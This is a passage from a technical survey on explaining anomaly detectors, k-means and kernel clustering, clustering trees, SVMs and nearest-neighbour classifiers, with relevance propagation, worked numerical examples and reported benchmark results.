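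*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) cites One-Class DTD, and other recent methods pursue the same goal differently. Like One-Class DTD, *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) measures outlierness by a negative logarithm, in this case of a probability density. It adds up gradients along a path to divide this score among the nodes leading to the anomalous variable in a graph. A sensor reading may be strange only because something upstream went wrong, and One-Class DTD would assign the relevance to the reading itself because it does not model such connections.

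*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) uses a detector that projects the data onto many directions and flags a point that stands out along some of them. Each direction is a list of feature weights, so it can serve as an explanation without a separate backward pass. A feature's share is the size of its weight times the distance between the point's value and the feature's median. Across a standard collection of anomaly-detection data sets, ranking features by this share had an average correlation of 0.80 with ranking them by the gradient of the detector's score. This agreement is weaker evidence than a test with known anomalies, since both methods could favour the same wrong features.

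## Clustering: explaining why a point belongs to its cluster

K-means finds its centroids $\mu_k$ by alternately assigning every data point to the nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of its points. The finished model returns only a cluster number, so explaining an assignment first requires a score. In their 2019 preprint on clustering, Kauffmann and colleagues obtain this score by replacing the hard assignment with a probability.

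### From distances to log-odds

Let $o_k = \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2$ be the squared distance from the point to centroid $k$. Soft assignment gives cluster $c$ the probability

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, o_c)}{\sum_k \exp(-\beta\, o_k)}.$$

The larger the stiffness $\beta$, the closer this comes to ordinary k-means, where the nearest cluster gets a probability of 1. The log-odds of membership are

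$$f_c = \log \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = \log \frac{\exp(-\beta\, o_c)}{\sum_{k \neq c} \exp(-\beta\, o_k)} = -\log \sum_{k \neq c} \exp\big(-\beta\,(o_k - o_c)\big).$$

The last expression is $\beta$ times a soft minimum, the pooling function introduced earlier, over the differences $h_k = o_k - o_c$. Each competing cluster $k$ has one difference, which is large if that cluster is much further from the point than the point's own cluster. The score measures how strongly the point belongs to its cluster. Because it is based on a soft minimum, a single competing cluster that is almost as close as the point's own keeps it low, however distant the others are.

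As in the earlier k-means example, the squared terms cancel, so each difference is linear in $x$:

$$h_k = \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2 = 2(\mu_c - \mu_k)^\top x + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2.$$

So k-means becomes a two-layer network. The first layer has one linear unit for each other cluster $k$, with weights $2(\mu_c - \mu_k)$, and the second takes the soft minimum of their outputs. Each cluster $c$ has its own network.

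### A worked case

In one example, the point $x = (1, 0)$ belongs to a cluster with its centroid at $(0, 0)$, the rival centroids are at $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and $\beta = 1$. The squared distance from $x$ to its own centroid is 1.

| | Rival A | Rival B |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Squared distance from $x$ | 9 | 5 |
| Difference $h_k$ | 8 | 4 |
| Weights | (−8, 0) | (0, −4) |
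| Bias | 16 | 4 |
| Share of the relevance | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Relevance | 0.07 | 3.91 |

The log-odds are $-\log(e^{-8} + e^{-4}) \approx 3.98$, or a probability of 0.98. Nearly all the relevance goes to rival B, because A is so much further away that it hardly affects the probability.

The relevance must then pass through the linear units to the two features, and how it is distributed depends heavily on the reference point. The preprint treats the origin as the simplest choice, which leads to the proportional rule with the bias as an extra input. The unit for rival B computes $0 \cdot 1 - 4 \cdot 0 + 4$. Both features contribute zero, so the bias receives all of the unit's relevance, 3.91. The obvious alternative is the midpoint between the two centroids, $m_k = (\mu_c + \mu_k)/2$. For rival B this is $(0, 1)$, and the second feature's contribution becomes $(0 - 1) \cdot (-4) = 4$, which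 is the unit's entire output.

| Reference point | First feature | Second feature | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | −0.07 | 0 | 4.05 |
| Origin, after adding 10 to every coordinate | −0.79 | −39.10 | 43.87 |
| Midpoint | 0.07 | 3.91 | 0 |
| Midpoint, after adding 10 to every coordinate | 0.07 | 3.91 | 0 |

(The preprint also corrects each bias for the pooling step, which would change the −0.07 to −0.14.)

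The second row gives the strongest argument against using the origin. Adding 10 to every coordinate of the point and the centroids does not change any distance or assignment, but the second feature goes from irrelevant to counting strongly against the assignment. Similarly, converting a data set's temperatures from kelvin to degrees Celsius would change the explanations.

Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that the origin can be far from the data and produce negative scores. The version that Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* uses the midpoint:

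$$R_i = \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{(x_i - m_{ik})\, w_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} - m_{i'k})\, w_{i'k}}\; R_k.$$

This rule conserves relevance and gives the same scores wherever the origin lies. When there are only two clusters, the scores are Shapley values with the midpoint as the reference.

The numerator equals $(x_i - \mu_{ik})^2 - (x_i - \mu_{ic})^2$, so a feature counts in favour of the assignment if the point is closer to its own centroid than to the rival's on that feature, and against it if the point is closer to the rival's. For example, with two centroids at $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 2)$, the point $(1, 1.5)$ belongs to the first cluster, and the difference in squared distances is 6. The first feature contributes 8 and the second −2.

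### The choice of stiffness

The log-odds can be negative even for a point's own cluster. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds in the worked case are −0.11, because the two rival clusters together have more than half the probability, although neither rival's centroid is nearer to the point than its own. For this reason the published version mainly uses the ordinary minimum of the differences as its score. That score is positive exactly when k-means assigns the point to the cluster, and $\beta$ only determines how the relevance is divided among the rivals.

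In the worked example, the ordinary minimum is 4. With $\beta = 1$, the two features receive 0.07 and 3.93. With $\beta = 0.25$, which would be the recommended setting if scores in the data averaged 4, they receive 1.08 and 2.92. The lower $\beta$ raises the first feature's share of the total from about 2% to 27%.

The log-odds are still useful for models that output probabilities. Kauffmann and colleagues show how to explain why a probability exceeds a threshold other than one half. For a threshold of 0.9, one subtracts $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ from the log-odds, which in the worked case leaves 1.78 to divide among the features.

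### Kernel k-means

K-means can only produce straight boundaries between clusters. Kernel k-means runs k-means in a kernel's feature space, so its clusters can curve around one another. With a Gaussian kernel, a point's similarity to a cluster is a sum of Gaussians centred on the cluster's stored points $u_j$, as in a one-class SVM, and the negative logarithm of this sum again measures outlierness.

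Write $\min^{\gamma}$ for the soft minimum with stiffness $\gamma$, $\max^{\gamma}$ for the corresponding soft maximum, and $C_k$ for the stored points of cluster $k$. Inserting the outlierness into the log-odds gives what the preprint calls the naive network:

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_{jk} &= \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2 + b_k && \text{distance to each stored point} \\
o_k &= {\min}^{\gamma}_{j \in C_k}\; d_{jk} && \text{distance to each cluster} \\
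h_k &= o_k - o_c && \text{comparison with each rival} \\
f_c &= \beta\, {\min}^{\beta}_{k \neq c}\; h_k && \text{log-odds}
\end{aligned}
$$

The constant $b_k$ adjusts for how spread out the cluster is. This network computes the right score but is poorly suited to LRP. Its first layer measures distance, which grows equally in every direction, so its units do not respond to any particular input direction. The network also subtracts one distance from the other only after computing both, so two large values can nearly cancel. If the distances are 105 and 101, the proportional rule multiplies the relevance by about 26 for one and −25 for the other. The epsilon rule is meant to damp this effect.

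The improved network does the subtraction first. It relies on the fact that a difference between two minima equals a minimum of maxima. If $r_j$ stands for the squared distances to a rival's stored points and $s_i$ for those to the cluster's own, then

$$\min_j r_j - \min_i s_i = \min_j \Big( \max_i\,(r_j - s_i) \Big).$$

Suppose a rival's stored points are at squared distances of 9 and 5, and the cluster's own at 1 and 4. The left side is $5 - 1 = 4$. On the right, the largest difference is 8 for the first rival point and 4 for the second, and the smaller of these is again 4. The soft versions obey the same identity, so the network becomes

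$$
\begin{aligned}
a_{ijk} &= 2(u_i - u_j)^\top x + b_{ijk} && \text{one own point against one rival point} \\
z_{jk} &= {\max}^{\gamma}_{i \in C_c}\; a_{ijk} && \text{best own point against each rival point} \\
h_k &= {\min}^{\gamma}_{j \in C_k}\; z_{jk} && \text{strongest point of each rival} \\
f_c &= \beta\, {\min}^{\beta}_{k \neq c}\; h_k && \text{strongest rival}
\end{aligned}
$$

All first-layer units are now linear. A point belongs to its cluster if, for every stored point in every other cluster, its own cluster has a stored point that is closer to it.

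The improved network is larger than the naive one because its first layer needs a unit for every pair of points. With 20 clusters of ten stored points each, the naive network has 200 distance units, while the improved one has 1,900 linear units for each cluster it explains. Kauffmann and colleagues calculate that the method requires less computation than integrated gradients with ten steps only if each cluster has fewer than about ten stored points.

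Some relevance is also lost during propagation. A first-layer unit is close to zero when $x$ is about equally far from the two points it compares, and the midpoint rule would then divide by a number close to zero. The published version passes on only the fraction $a_{ijk}/h_k$ of such a unit's relevance, so the scores of a kernel model need not add up to its output.

### Deep k-means

Many systems first run images or texts through a neural network and then cluster its activations. Explaining these cluster assignments takes little extra work. The linear units take the activations $a$ as input instead of $x$, with the same weights $2(\mu_c - \mu_k)$. LRP then continues from the activations back through the network, using the usual rules for its layers.

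Some deep methods compute probabilities from the products $\mu_k^\top a$ instead of distances. The weights are then $\mu_c - \mu_k$, and the ordinary minimum gives the logarithm of the ratio between the cluster's probability and that of the most probable other cluster. Other popular methods compute the probabilities with a Student's t formula. Kauffmann and colleagues note that these methods cannot be rewritten in a similar way, although they approach ordinary k-means when the clusters are far apart.

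### Handwritten digits

The first experiments, from 2019, used the ten digit classes of the MNIST collection as fixed clusters instead of learning clusters, and tested how well three kinds of model could represent them. The standard model used the average image of each digit as its centroid, the kernel model stored ten points per digit, and the deep model was a three-layer network trained on the k-means error. The standard model assigned 63% of the images to the right digit, and the other two each assigned more than 90% correctly.

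The explanations reflected this difference. The relevance from standard k-means varied in intensity and did not line up well with the strokes, while the other two models produced more even patterns. For a 3, relevance fell on two gaps at the left edge that would turn the digit into an 8 if filled with ink. The network also represents each rival cluster separately, so one can trace the relevance that passed through any one of them. For one 3, the main rivals were the clusters of fives, twos and eights, and the top of the digit set it apart from the fives.

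In the preprint's feature-removal test, the researchers replaced pixels with those of the nearest image at which the cluster score reaches zero. They ranked all pixels of all images in one list, so a method also had to give larger scores to images with stronger evidence. Two methods that need more computation won the test, helped by a shared reference point.

The published version replaced this test with the one that adds features back to an empty data point, in which the method won most comparisons. One of the losing methods scores each feature by the difference in squared distance to the nearest rival and to the point's own centroid. The midpoint rule produces the same scores when $\beta$ is very large, so the gap between the two methods measures the benefit of considering several rivals at once. On five data sets with six to eight clusters, the gap was between 1.65 and 3.99 points out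 of 100. With two clusters there is only one rival, and the methods performed equally well.

Much simpler rankings sometimes did about as well. Ordering features by their squared values scored 95.12 on census data, against 95.21 for the full method, and 87.28 on sales data, against 87.21. Every feature was first shifted to an average of zero, so a large squared value already shows that a point is far from average on that feature.

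### Newsgroup posts

Kauffmann and colleagues used the 20 Newsgroups dataset to study a clustering that was not fixed in advance. They averaged the word vectors of each post and trained a kernel k-means model with 20 clusters, starting from the true newsgroups and letting the assignments change during training. The resulting clustering looks poor when measured by purity, which was 45%, meaning that fewer than half of the posts matched the main newsgroup of their cluster.

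The word scores made the clustering look better. Two posts from different newsgroups were in the same cluster because of words such as "evidence", "court" and "warrant". Another pair, one about motorcycle specifications and one offering a car rack for bikes, shared "bike", "car" and several brand names. The published version repeats the experiment with a different measure, the adjusted Rand index, which measures the agreement between two groupings, corrected for chance. The clustering scored 32%, compared with 45% for a model whose assignments stayed fixed to the true groups, so even perfect labels would not have produced a high score with these document vectors.

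The researchers conclude that the explanations support the clusters, but some can just as easily be read as evidence against them. "Bike" probably means a motorcycle in one post and a bicycle in the other, and a single word vector cannot separate the two meanings. In the published version, a post about the planet Mercury shares a cluster with one from an atheism group that mentions atoms and electrons only to argue that morals, unlike these, cannot be observed. The relevance scores correctly identify the physics words as the reason. A reader might see this as a sensible link or as a sign that the clustering has missed the subject of the second post. A handful of selected posts cannot show how common either case is.

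### Clusters inside an image network

K-means can also summarise what a network has learned. Kauffmann and colleagues fed one picture into VGG-16 and treated the activations at each position of a layer as a data point. They grouped these points into eight clusters and propagated each cluster's score back to the pixels, which gave eight heatmaps in place of hundreds of units.

In a drawing of a spiral, clusters in the third of the network's five blocks responded to edges of particular orientations and colours, and clusters in the fourth responded to the angle of the curve. In a painting of dogs playing poker, the third block had clusters for the green background and for the texture of fur. The fifth block had separate clusters for the lamp, a picture on the wall and the dogs, and the dog cluster no longer covered their fur.

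A test on photographs with hand-drawn object outlines gave this some quantitative support. With four clusters per image, the heatmaps matched the outlines better than the alternatives' heatmaps did in every block except the last, where a version of NetDissect did better. NetDissect had learned from images with labelled concepts, while the clusters used no labels beyond those used to train VGG-16 originally. The match was best in the lower layers, which suggests that colour and texture mark out an object's area better than abstract features do.

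### Market states in the S&P 500

Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022) also applied the method to finance in *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500 Financial Data*, which studies the American stock market from 1992 to 2012. They grouped the shares of 249 companies into ten industrial sectors and computed the 45 correlations between sectors over a moving window of 40 trading days. Earlier researchers had found eight clusters in such data and interpreted them as states of the economy, such as growth or crisis. Wand and colleagues reproduced the clusters with ordinary k-means, because the earlier hierarchical version did not fit the explanation method, and applied the midpoint rule to every trading day.

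To explain whole clusters rather than single days, the researchers had to combine thousands of explanations. Averages were unreliable because a few days had extreme scores, so they counted how often each correlation was the most relevant one that day. For most clusters, a few correlations stood out clearly. The last cluster, which earlier work had described only as a time when all sectors moved together, depended heavily on the correlation between energy and finance. A strong correlation was not necessarily relevant, since it might be equally strong in the other clusters.

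They then took the top correlation of each cluster, eight in all, and trained neural networks to predict the cluster from these alone. These networks were right on 89.5% of days on average, and networks given eight randomly chosen correlations did noticeably worse. This is good evidence that the scores identify informative features, but weaker evidence that they identify the best ones, because the study did not compare them with a standard feature-selection method. Neighbouring days also share 39 of their 40 days of data, so the test days closely resembled training days unless the researchers kept the two periods apart.

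Wand and colleagues infer that the energy sector has a major influence on whether the economy is in crisis. Relevance scores show only which correlations distinguish one cluster from another, so they cannot establish this influence. The clusters also leave out companies that went bankrupt or merged during the period, as the researchers point out.

### Clustering trees

Another line of research makes the clustering itself readable. Dasgupta, Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian proposed threshold trees in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020). Each branch of such a tree compares one feature with one number, and each of the $k$ leaves is a cluster. For the three centroids of the worked case, a suitable tree is:

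1. If the first feature is above 2, the point belongs to cluster A.
2. Otherwise, if the second feature is above 1, it belongs to cluster B.
3. Otherwise, it belongs to the cluster at the origin.

The tree assigns $(1, 0)$ to its cluster because the point's first feature is at most 2 and its second is at most 1. The tree and k-means assign the same points to the cluster at the origin, but the tree puts $(2.5, 3)$ in A even though B's centroid is closer, at a squared distance of 7.25 instead of 11.25. The k-means boundary between A and B is diagonal, and a tree of single-feature thresholds can only approximate it.

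Researchers call the resulting loss the price of explainability, defined as the objective value of the best tree clustering divided by that of the best unrestricted one. The k-means objective is the total squared distance from the points to their centres. For k-medians, a related method, it is the total distance, where each distance is the sum of the absolute differences on each feature. The original algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering and repeatedly adds the threshold that separates the fewest points from their centres. According to *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021), Dasgupta and colleagues proved that this algorithm's objective value is at most of order $k$ times that of the starting clustering for k-medians and of order $k^2$ times for k-means, and found data sets where any tree's value is at least of order $\log k$ times that of the best unrestricted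 clustering.

Later work has nearly closed these gaps. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) shows that for k-medians, choosing thresholds at random gives an expected cost of at most $1 + H_{k-1}$ times the original, where $H_{k-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k-1}$. That is a factor of 2 for two clusters, 3.6 for eight and 4.5 for twenty. The bound for k-means is much worse. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) summarises the results: the best bound grows slightly faster than $k$ and cannot be improved by much. These are worst-case bounds, and a tree may add almost no cost on data whose clusters differ in single features.

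Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I*, describes an AI research agent that has since strengthened the guarantee for k-medians. The agent proved that a method without random choices can reach the factor $1 + H_{k-1}$ when the number of clusters or features is fixed. It also devised versions that protect the privacy of the people in the data.

Until recently, most of these algorithms needed centroids. Argov and Wagner remove this requirement. They represent a clustering as a graph that links every two points in the same cluster, then look for thresholds that cut few links relative to the size of the parts. Their trees can therefore approximate clusterings from kernel k-means or spectral clustering, including those that separate two interlocking half-moons, which ordinary k-means cannot do. Standard classification trees performed poorly in their larger experiments, although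 earlier work had suggested that such trees were good enough for this task.

A tree that replaces the clustering with thresholds on single features gives an exact explanation, because the rule a person reads is the rule that assigns the points. But the tree changes the clusters, and its rule is only as clear as the features, so thresholds on single pixels or on the numbers in a word vector would explain little. Relevance scores leave the clusters unchanged and work on pixels and words, but they depend on a reference point and a stiffness that someone has to choose. Trees that instead compare weighted sums of features with a threshold can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, since its boundaries are linear, but they are then about as hard to read as the linear units in the neuralized model.

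### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) applies this idea to single points. (It presents local explanation of clusterings as a problem nobody had addressed, although the relevance method had been in print for more than two years.) For k-means, the smallest change moves the point at right angles to the boundary with a rival, which is the direction from its own centroid to the rival's. The point reaches the boundary after a distance of

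$$\frac{h_k}{2\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu_k \rVert}.$$

In the worked example, this distance is $8/8 = 1$ for rival A and $4/4 = 1$ for rival B. Raising either feature by 1 takes the point to the edge of its cluster, so the two features matter equally for how secure the assignment is, yet their relevance scores were 0.07 and 3.91.

Both answers are correct. The log-odds depend on differences in squared distance, and these change twice as fast on the way to A's border because A's centroid is twice as far from the point's own centroid as B's is. A is therefore a negligible competitor at the point's current position, even though its border is no further away than B's. The relevance is more useful for finding which other cluster the point most resembles, while the distance to the boundary is more useful for finding how much a customer's spending would have to change before the customer counted as a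 different type.

### DBSCAN and hierarchical clustering

Neither approach carries over easily to DBSCAN, a popular algorithm that finds clusters of any shape. It has two settings, a radius $\varepsilon$ and a minimum number of points. A point with at least that many points within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another are joined into a cluster, along with any other points within the radius of a core point. All remaining points are treated as noise. The algorithm has no centroids or membership probabilities, and its assignments provide no gradient.

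Kauffmann and colleagues propose a kernel k-means surrogate for such algorithms but report no experiment with it. In *ExDBSCAN*, Matthews, Zimek and colleagues (2026) object that a surrogate classifier uses its own measure of similarity, and this objection applies here too, though with less force. DBSCAN groups the two ends of a long, winding cluster only because a chain of core points connects them, and a kernel model with ten stored points per cluster may not follow that chain.

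Matthews and colleagues offer the first counterfactual explanations designed for DBSCAN. They keep the clustering fixed and count a new point as a member of a cluster if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of the cluster's core points. Their method generates several altered versions of a point that would join a chosen cluster. It looks for versions that are close to the original but far from one another, and measures the distances between versions along chains of core points instead of in a straight line. On 30 data sets, every version joined the chosen cluster, as the construction guarantees, and the versions were closer to the original points and more varied than those from four general-purpose methods.

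The membership rule in that study is a minimum over distances, which is the form that neuralization requires. One could score a point by how far its distance from the nearest core point falls below $\varepsilon$, then divide that score among the features. This would explain why the point is linked to that core point, but not why the core point belongs to the cluster.

Several methods partly explain hierarchical clustering, which merges or splits groups step by step. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) presents a system that describes each cluster by rules, using only the data and the finished clusters. Its worked example is a hierarchical clustering of census records. The rules describe a cluster as a whole and do not use information about how the algorithm formed it. Wand and colleagues suggest explaining each split separately when a hierarchy is built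 by repeatedly splitting the data in two with k-means. Each side of a split has only one rival, so its score is a single linear unit, and the midpoint rule would apply without having to choose a stiffness.

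## Kernel classifiers and nearest neighbours: testing whether the rewriting helps

An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) already has a score whose sign gives the class, so any explanation method can start from that score. In 2025, Bley and colleagues still rewrote the SVM and the k-nearest-neighbour classifier as networks. Because other methods can explain the original SVM, the researchers could test what the rewriting adds.

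### Peaks around the training points

With a Gaussian kernel, the SVM's score is

$$f(x) = P(x) - N(x) + \theta, \qquad P(x) = \sum_{i \in C_+} \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - u_i \rVert^2}, \qquad N(x) = \sum_{j \in C_-} \alpha_j\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2}.$$

$C_+$ and $C_-$ are the support vectors of the positive and negative classes, and $\theta$ is the bias. $P$ and $N$ measure the point's total similarity to each class. A larger $\gamma$ allows a more curved boundary.

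Each positive support vector adds a peak to $f$, and each negative one adds a dip. Beyond a peak, the score falls even if the point is moving away from the other class. Suppose one positive support vector is at (2, 1) and one negative one is at (0, 0), both with a weight of 1, and that $\gamma = 1$ and $\theta = 0$. The boundary runs halfway between them. The score is 0.99 at (2, 1) but only 0.37 at $x = (3, 1)$, which is further from the boundary.

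The slope at $x$ is therefore misleading. Setting the first feature to 0 turns the point negative, so this feature supports the positive class, but gradient × input gives it −2.21, as if it counted against that class. The second feature gets a score close to 0, and setting it to 0 does not turn the point negative.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the $k$ closest training points, has no useful slope at all.

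Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues had already pointed out in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) that an SVM's slope can have the wrong sign outside the data clusters. They approximated the classifier with a smooth surrogate that outputs class probabilities, and used the surrogate's slope instead. For a nearest-neighbour classifier of iris flowers, the surrogate had an error of 3%. Its slope indicated that *Iris setosa* differs from *Iris versicolor* in having smaller petals, and that *Iris virginica* differs from it in having larger ones. However, the slope explains the surrogate, not the original classifier.

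Bach and colleagues kept the original SVM and expanded its score around a nearby point on the boundary. In the example, the nearest boundary point is (1.2, 0.1), and the expansion assigns relevances of 1.69 and 0.42 to the two features. These rank the features correctly but sum to 2.11 instead of 0.37, because the score curves between the input and that point. The method also has to search for a boundary point for every input. It was designed for kernel classifiers, so Bley and colleagues overstate their case when they say they know of no earlier attempt at a method specific to distance-based classifiers.

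### From a difference to a ratio

The rewritten SVM has one linear unit for every pair of support vectors from opposite classes, followed by a soft maximum over the positive class and a soft minimum over the negative class:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_{ij} &= (x - m_{ij})^\top w_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{\gamma} \log \tfrac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}, \qquad w_{ij} = 2(u_i - u_j), \qquad m_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_i + u_j) \\
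h_j &= {\max}^{\gamma}_{i \in C_+}\; z_{ij} \\
g(x) &= {\min}^{\gamma}_{j \in C_-}\; h_j
\end{aligned}
$$

Apart from the constant, $z_{ij}$ is the squared distance to the negative support vector minus the squared distance to the positive one. Kernel k-means has the same structure, with clusters in place of classes.

Without a bias, the three layers simplify to

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{P(x)}{N(x)}.$$

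The original score is the difference between the two similarities, $P - N$, and the new score is the logarithm of their ratio, $\log(P/N)$. Both are positive exactly when $P$ is larger than $N$, so the decision boundary is the same. If there is a bias, its absolute value is added to $P$ when the bias is positive and to $N$ when it is negative.

The two scores can differ widely away from the boundary. At $x = (3, 1)$, $P$ is 0.37 and $N$ is 0.00005, which gives $f = 0.37$ and $g = 9$. A point with $P = 0.90$ and $N = 0.53$ also has $f = 0.37$, but its $g$ is only 0.53. An explanation of $g$ accounts for how clearly one class outweighs the other in relative terms. It does not account for the value of $f$, which matters to anyone who uses $f$ to rank cases. A user with a non-zero cut-off, such as 0.5, can subtract it from $f$ before the rewriting, which makes it part of the bias.

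For nearest neighbours, let $k$ be odd and $q = (k+1)/2$, the number of votes needed to win. The network takes the $q$-th largest value over the positive points and then the $q$-th smallest over the negative ones. The result is the squared distance to the $q$-th nearest negative point minus the squared distance to the $q$-th nearest positive point.

With $k = 3$, suppose the closest positive points are at squared distances of 1, 2 and 7 from the input, and the closest negative ones are at 3, 4 and 5. The positive class wins the vote by two to one. The second-nearest positive and negative points are at 2 and 4, so $g = 2$. Moving the input slightly changes $g$ but not the vote, so $g$ has a gradient that the explanation can use.

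### The propagation rule

LRP first divides $g$ among the pairs, giving each a share $p_i\,p_j$. With the recommended stiffness $\beta = \gamma$, $p_i$ is support vector $i$'s fraction of its class's total similarity. For nearest neighbours, the recommended setting gives equal shares to the $k$ nearest points of each class.

The method then treats these shares as constants and expands each linear unit at a reference point $\eta\, m_{ij}$, which lies between the origin ($\eta = 0$) and the midpoint of the pair ($\eta = 1$). The relevance of feature $r$ is

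$$R_r = \sum_{i \in C_+} \sum_{j \in C_-} (x_r - \eta\, m_{ij,r})\, w_{ij,r}\; p_i\, p_j.$$

The example has only one pair, with weights (4, 2) and midpoint (1, 0.5), so that pair receives the whole share.

| Method | Score explained | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input on $f$ | 0.37 | −2.21 | 0.00 | −2.21 |
| Expansion at the boundary | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.42 | 2.11 |
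| LRP on $g$, η = 0 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| LRP on $g$, η = 0.4 | 9 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 12 |
| LRP on $g$, η = 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Only the midpoint conserves relevance here. $g$ is −5 at the origin rather than zero, so with $\eta = 0$ the feature relevances sum to 14 instead of 9. With many support vectors, even the midpoint conserves relevance only approximately.

The clustering method had stopped using the origin as a reference point because shifting the data changed the explanations. Bley and colleagues partly return to it, using data standardised so that the origin is the average point. They argue that the midpoint suits sharp changes in the model's response, while a point nearer the origin suits smooth boundaries that depend on many competing pairs.

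The rule does not require listing every pair. Because $p_i$ is the same whichever negative support vector $i$ is paired with, the double sum splits into two single ones at each end of the range:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_r^{(\eta=0)} &= 2 x_r \Big( \sum_i p_i\, u_{i,r} - \sum_j p_j\, u_{j,r} \Big), \\
R_r^{(\eta=1)} &= \sum_j p_j\, (x_r - u_{j,r})^2 - \sum_i p_i\, (x_r - u_{i,r})^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

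Any other $\eta$ gives a weighted average of the two, with weights $1 - \eta$ and $\eta$. With 500 support vectors per class, the sums run over 1,000 support vectors instead of 250,000 pairs, so an explanation takes about as much computation as two evaluations of the classifier.

The second formula reads like the midpoint rule for k-means, with weighted positive and negative examples in place of the two centroids.

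### Results on eleven data sets

Bley and colleagues ran a feature-removal test on eleven data sets, with inputs ranging from six features to 784 pixels. They filled in the removed features with a density model, as in the clustering test. After each removal they recorded +1 if the classifier kept its original answer and −1 if the answer had flipped. A lower average is better.

For SVMs, LRP came first on six data sets and second on two. For nearest neighbours it beat both occlusion and SHAP on nine. These are some of the results:

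| Data set | Classifier | Occlusion | SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST (medical images) | SVM | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.040 |
| Wine Quality | SVM | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.277 |
| Car Evaluation | SVM | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.058 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (medical images) | Nearest neighbours | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.189 |
| Raisin | Nearest neighbours | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.623 |
| Car Evaluation | Nearest neighbours | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.111 |

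The gap on images is large. Removing one pixel rarely changes a vote, so occlusion gets almost no information from a nearest-neighbour classifier. But on the Raisin data, LRP's lead over SHAP is smaller than the estimated standard deviation of 0.022. On the Rice data, plain sensitivity analysis gave the best explanations of the SVM.

SHAP was at a disadvantage on the larger data sets because it used only ten random orders of removing features. On SVMs, it came first for Car Evaluation, Real Estate Valuation and Raisin, which have only six or seven features. Part of LRP's lead elsewhere may therefore come from sampling error in SHAP.

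The test records only the class, which is all that $f$ and $g$ have in common. This makes it a fair comparison of methods that start from different scores, but it favours explanations of the class and would penalise a correct explanation of the size of $f$.

### Rewriting against propagation

To separate the effect of rewriting from that of the propagation rules, Bley and colleagues explained each SVM with gradient × input on $f$, gradient × input on $g$, and the full LRP method. Rewriting alone improved the result on every data set, and the propagation rules improved it further overall. The score fell from 0.589 with gradient × input on $f$ to 0.354 with full LRP on PneumoniaMNIST, and from 0.460 to 0.277 on Wine Quality. The gains were largest where $\gamma$ was high, as expected if the peaks cause the problem.

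The last step measures only the effect of moving the reference point away from the origin, because LRP with $\beta = \gamma$ and $\eta = 0$ is identical to gradient × input on $g$. On the Breast Cancer data, where $\gamma$ was 0.01, the recommended $\eta$ is 0, so the step has no effect. The whole method improved the score there only from 0.505 to 0.503.

The researchers based the recommended settings on their analysis of 130 artificial data sets. For SVMs, on data scaled to a median distance of 1, they set $\eta = 0.4 \log_{10} \gamma + 0.4$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. For nearest neighbours, $\eta$ is always 0.8. They chose these values, which did well on the same feature-removal measure that the main comparison uses. The tuning was legitimate because it used different data, but the competing methods had no such tuning.

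The ablation is good evidence that a Gaussian SVM's own score is a poor starting point for gradient methods. It does not show whether LRP is the best way to explain the new score $g$, because the researchers did not run SHAP or occlusion on it.

### Exact Shapley values

SHAP's sampling error can be avoided for these SVMs. *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) adapted Shapley values to kernel models but still approximated them. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) compute them exactly in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*. Because a Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per feature, they can remove a feature by setting its factor to 1. This treats the point as if it matched every support vector on that feature, as the adapted removal test for one-class SVMs also does.

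Their method's running time grows with the square of the number of features, instead of doubling with each added feature. On models with 50 features, it needed about two seconds per explanation, compared with around 30 for sampling methods. They also found that 200 sampled subsets gave an average relative error of about 0.005 with 10 features and above 9 with 50.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) went further by replacing the sum over subsets with an integral over one variable, which can be computed from a few points with a guaranteed limit on the error. On a survival model with 396,065 features, an exact explanation took about five minutes, while one with an error of at most one millionth took 0.36 seconds.

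But exact Shapley values of $f$ still describe a score with peaks. In the two-point example, they are 0.05 for the first feature and 0.32 for the second. They correctly add up to 0.37, but they rank the feature that decides the class last. The point lies beyond the positive support vector on the first feature, which lowers $f$, and matches it exactly on the second. Exact calculation removes the sampling error, but the choice of score matters as much as before. The fast algorithms need a sum of products, so they do not apply directly to $g$, which is a logarithm.

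### Wine and molecules

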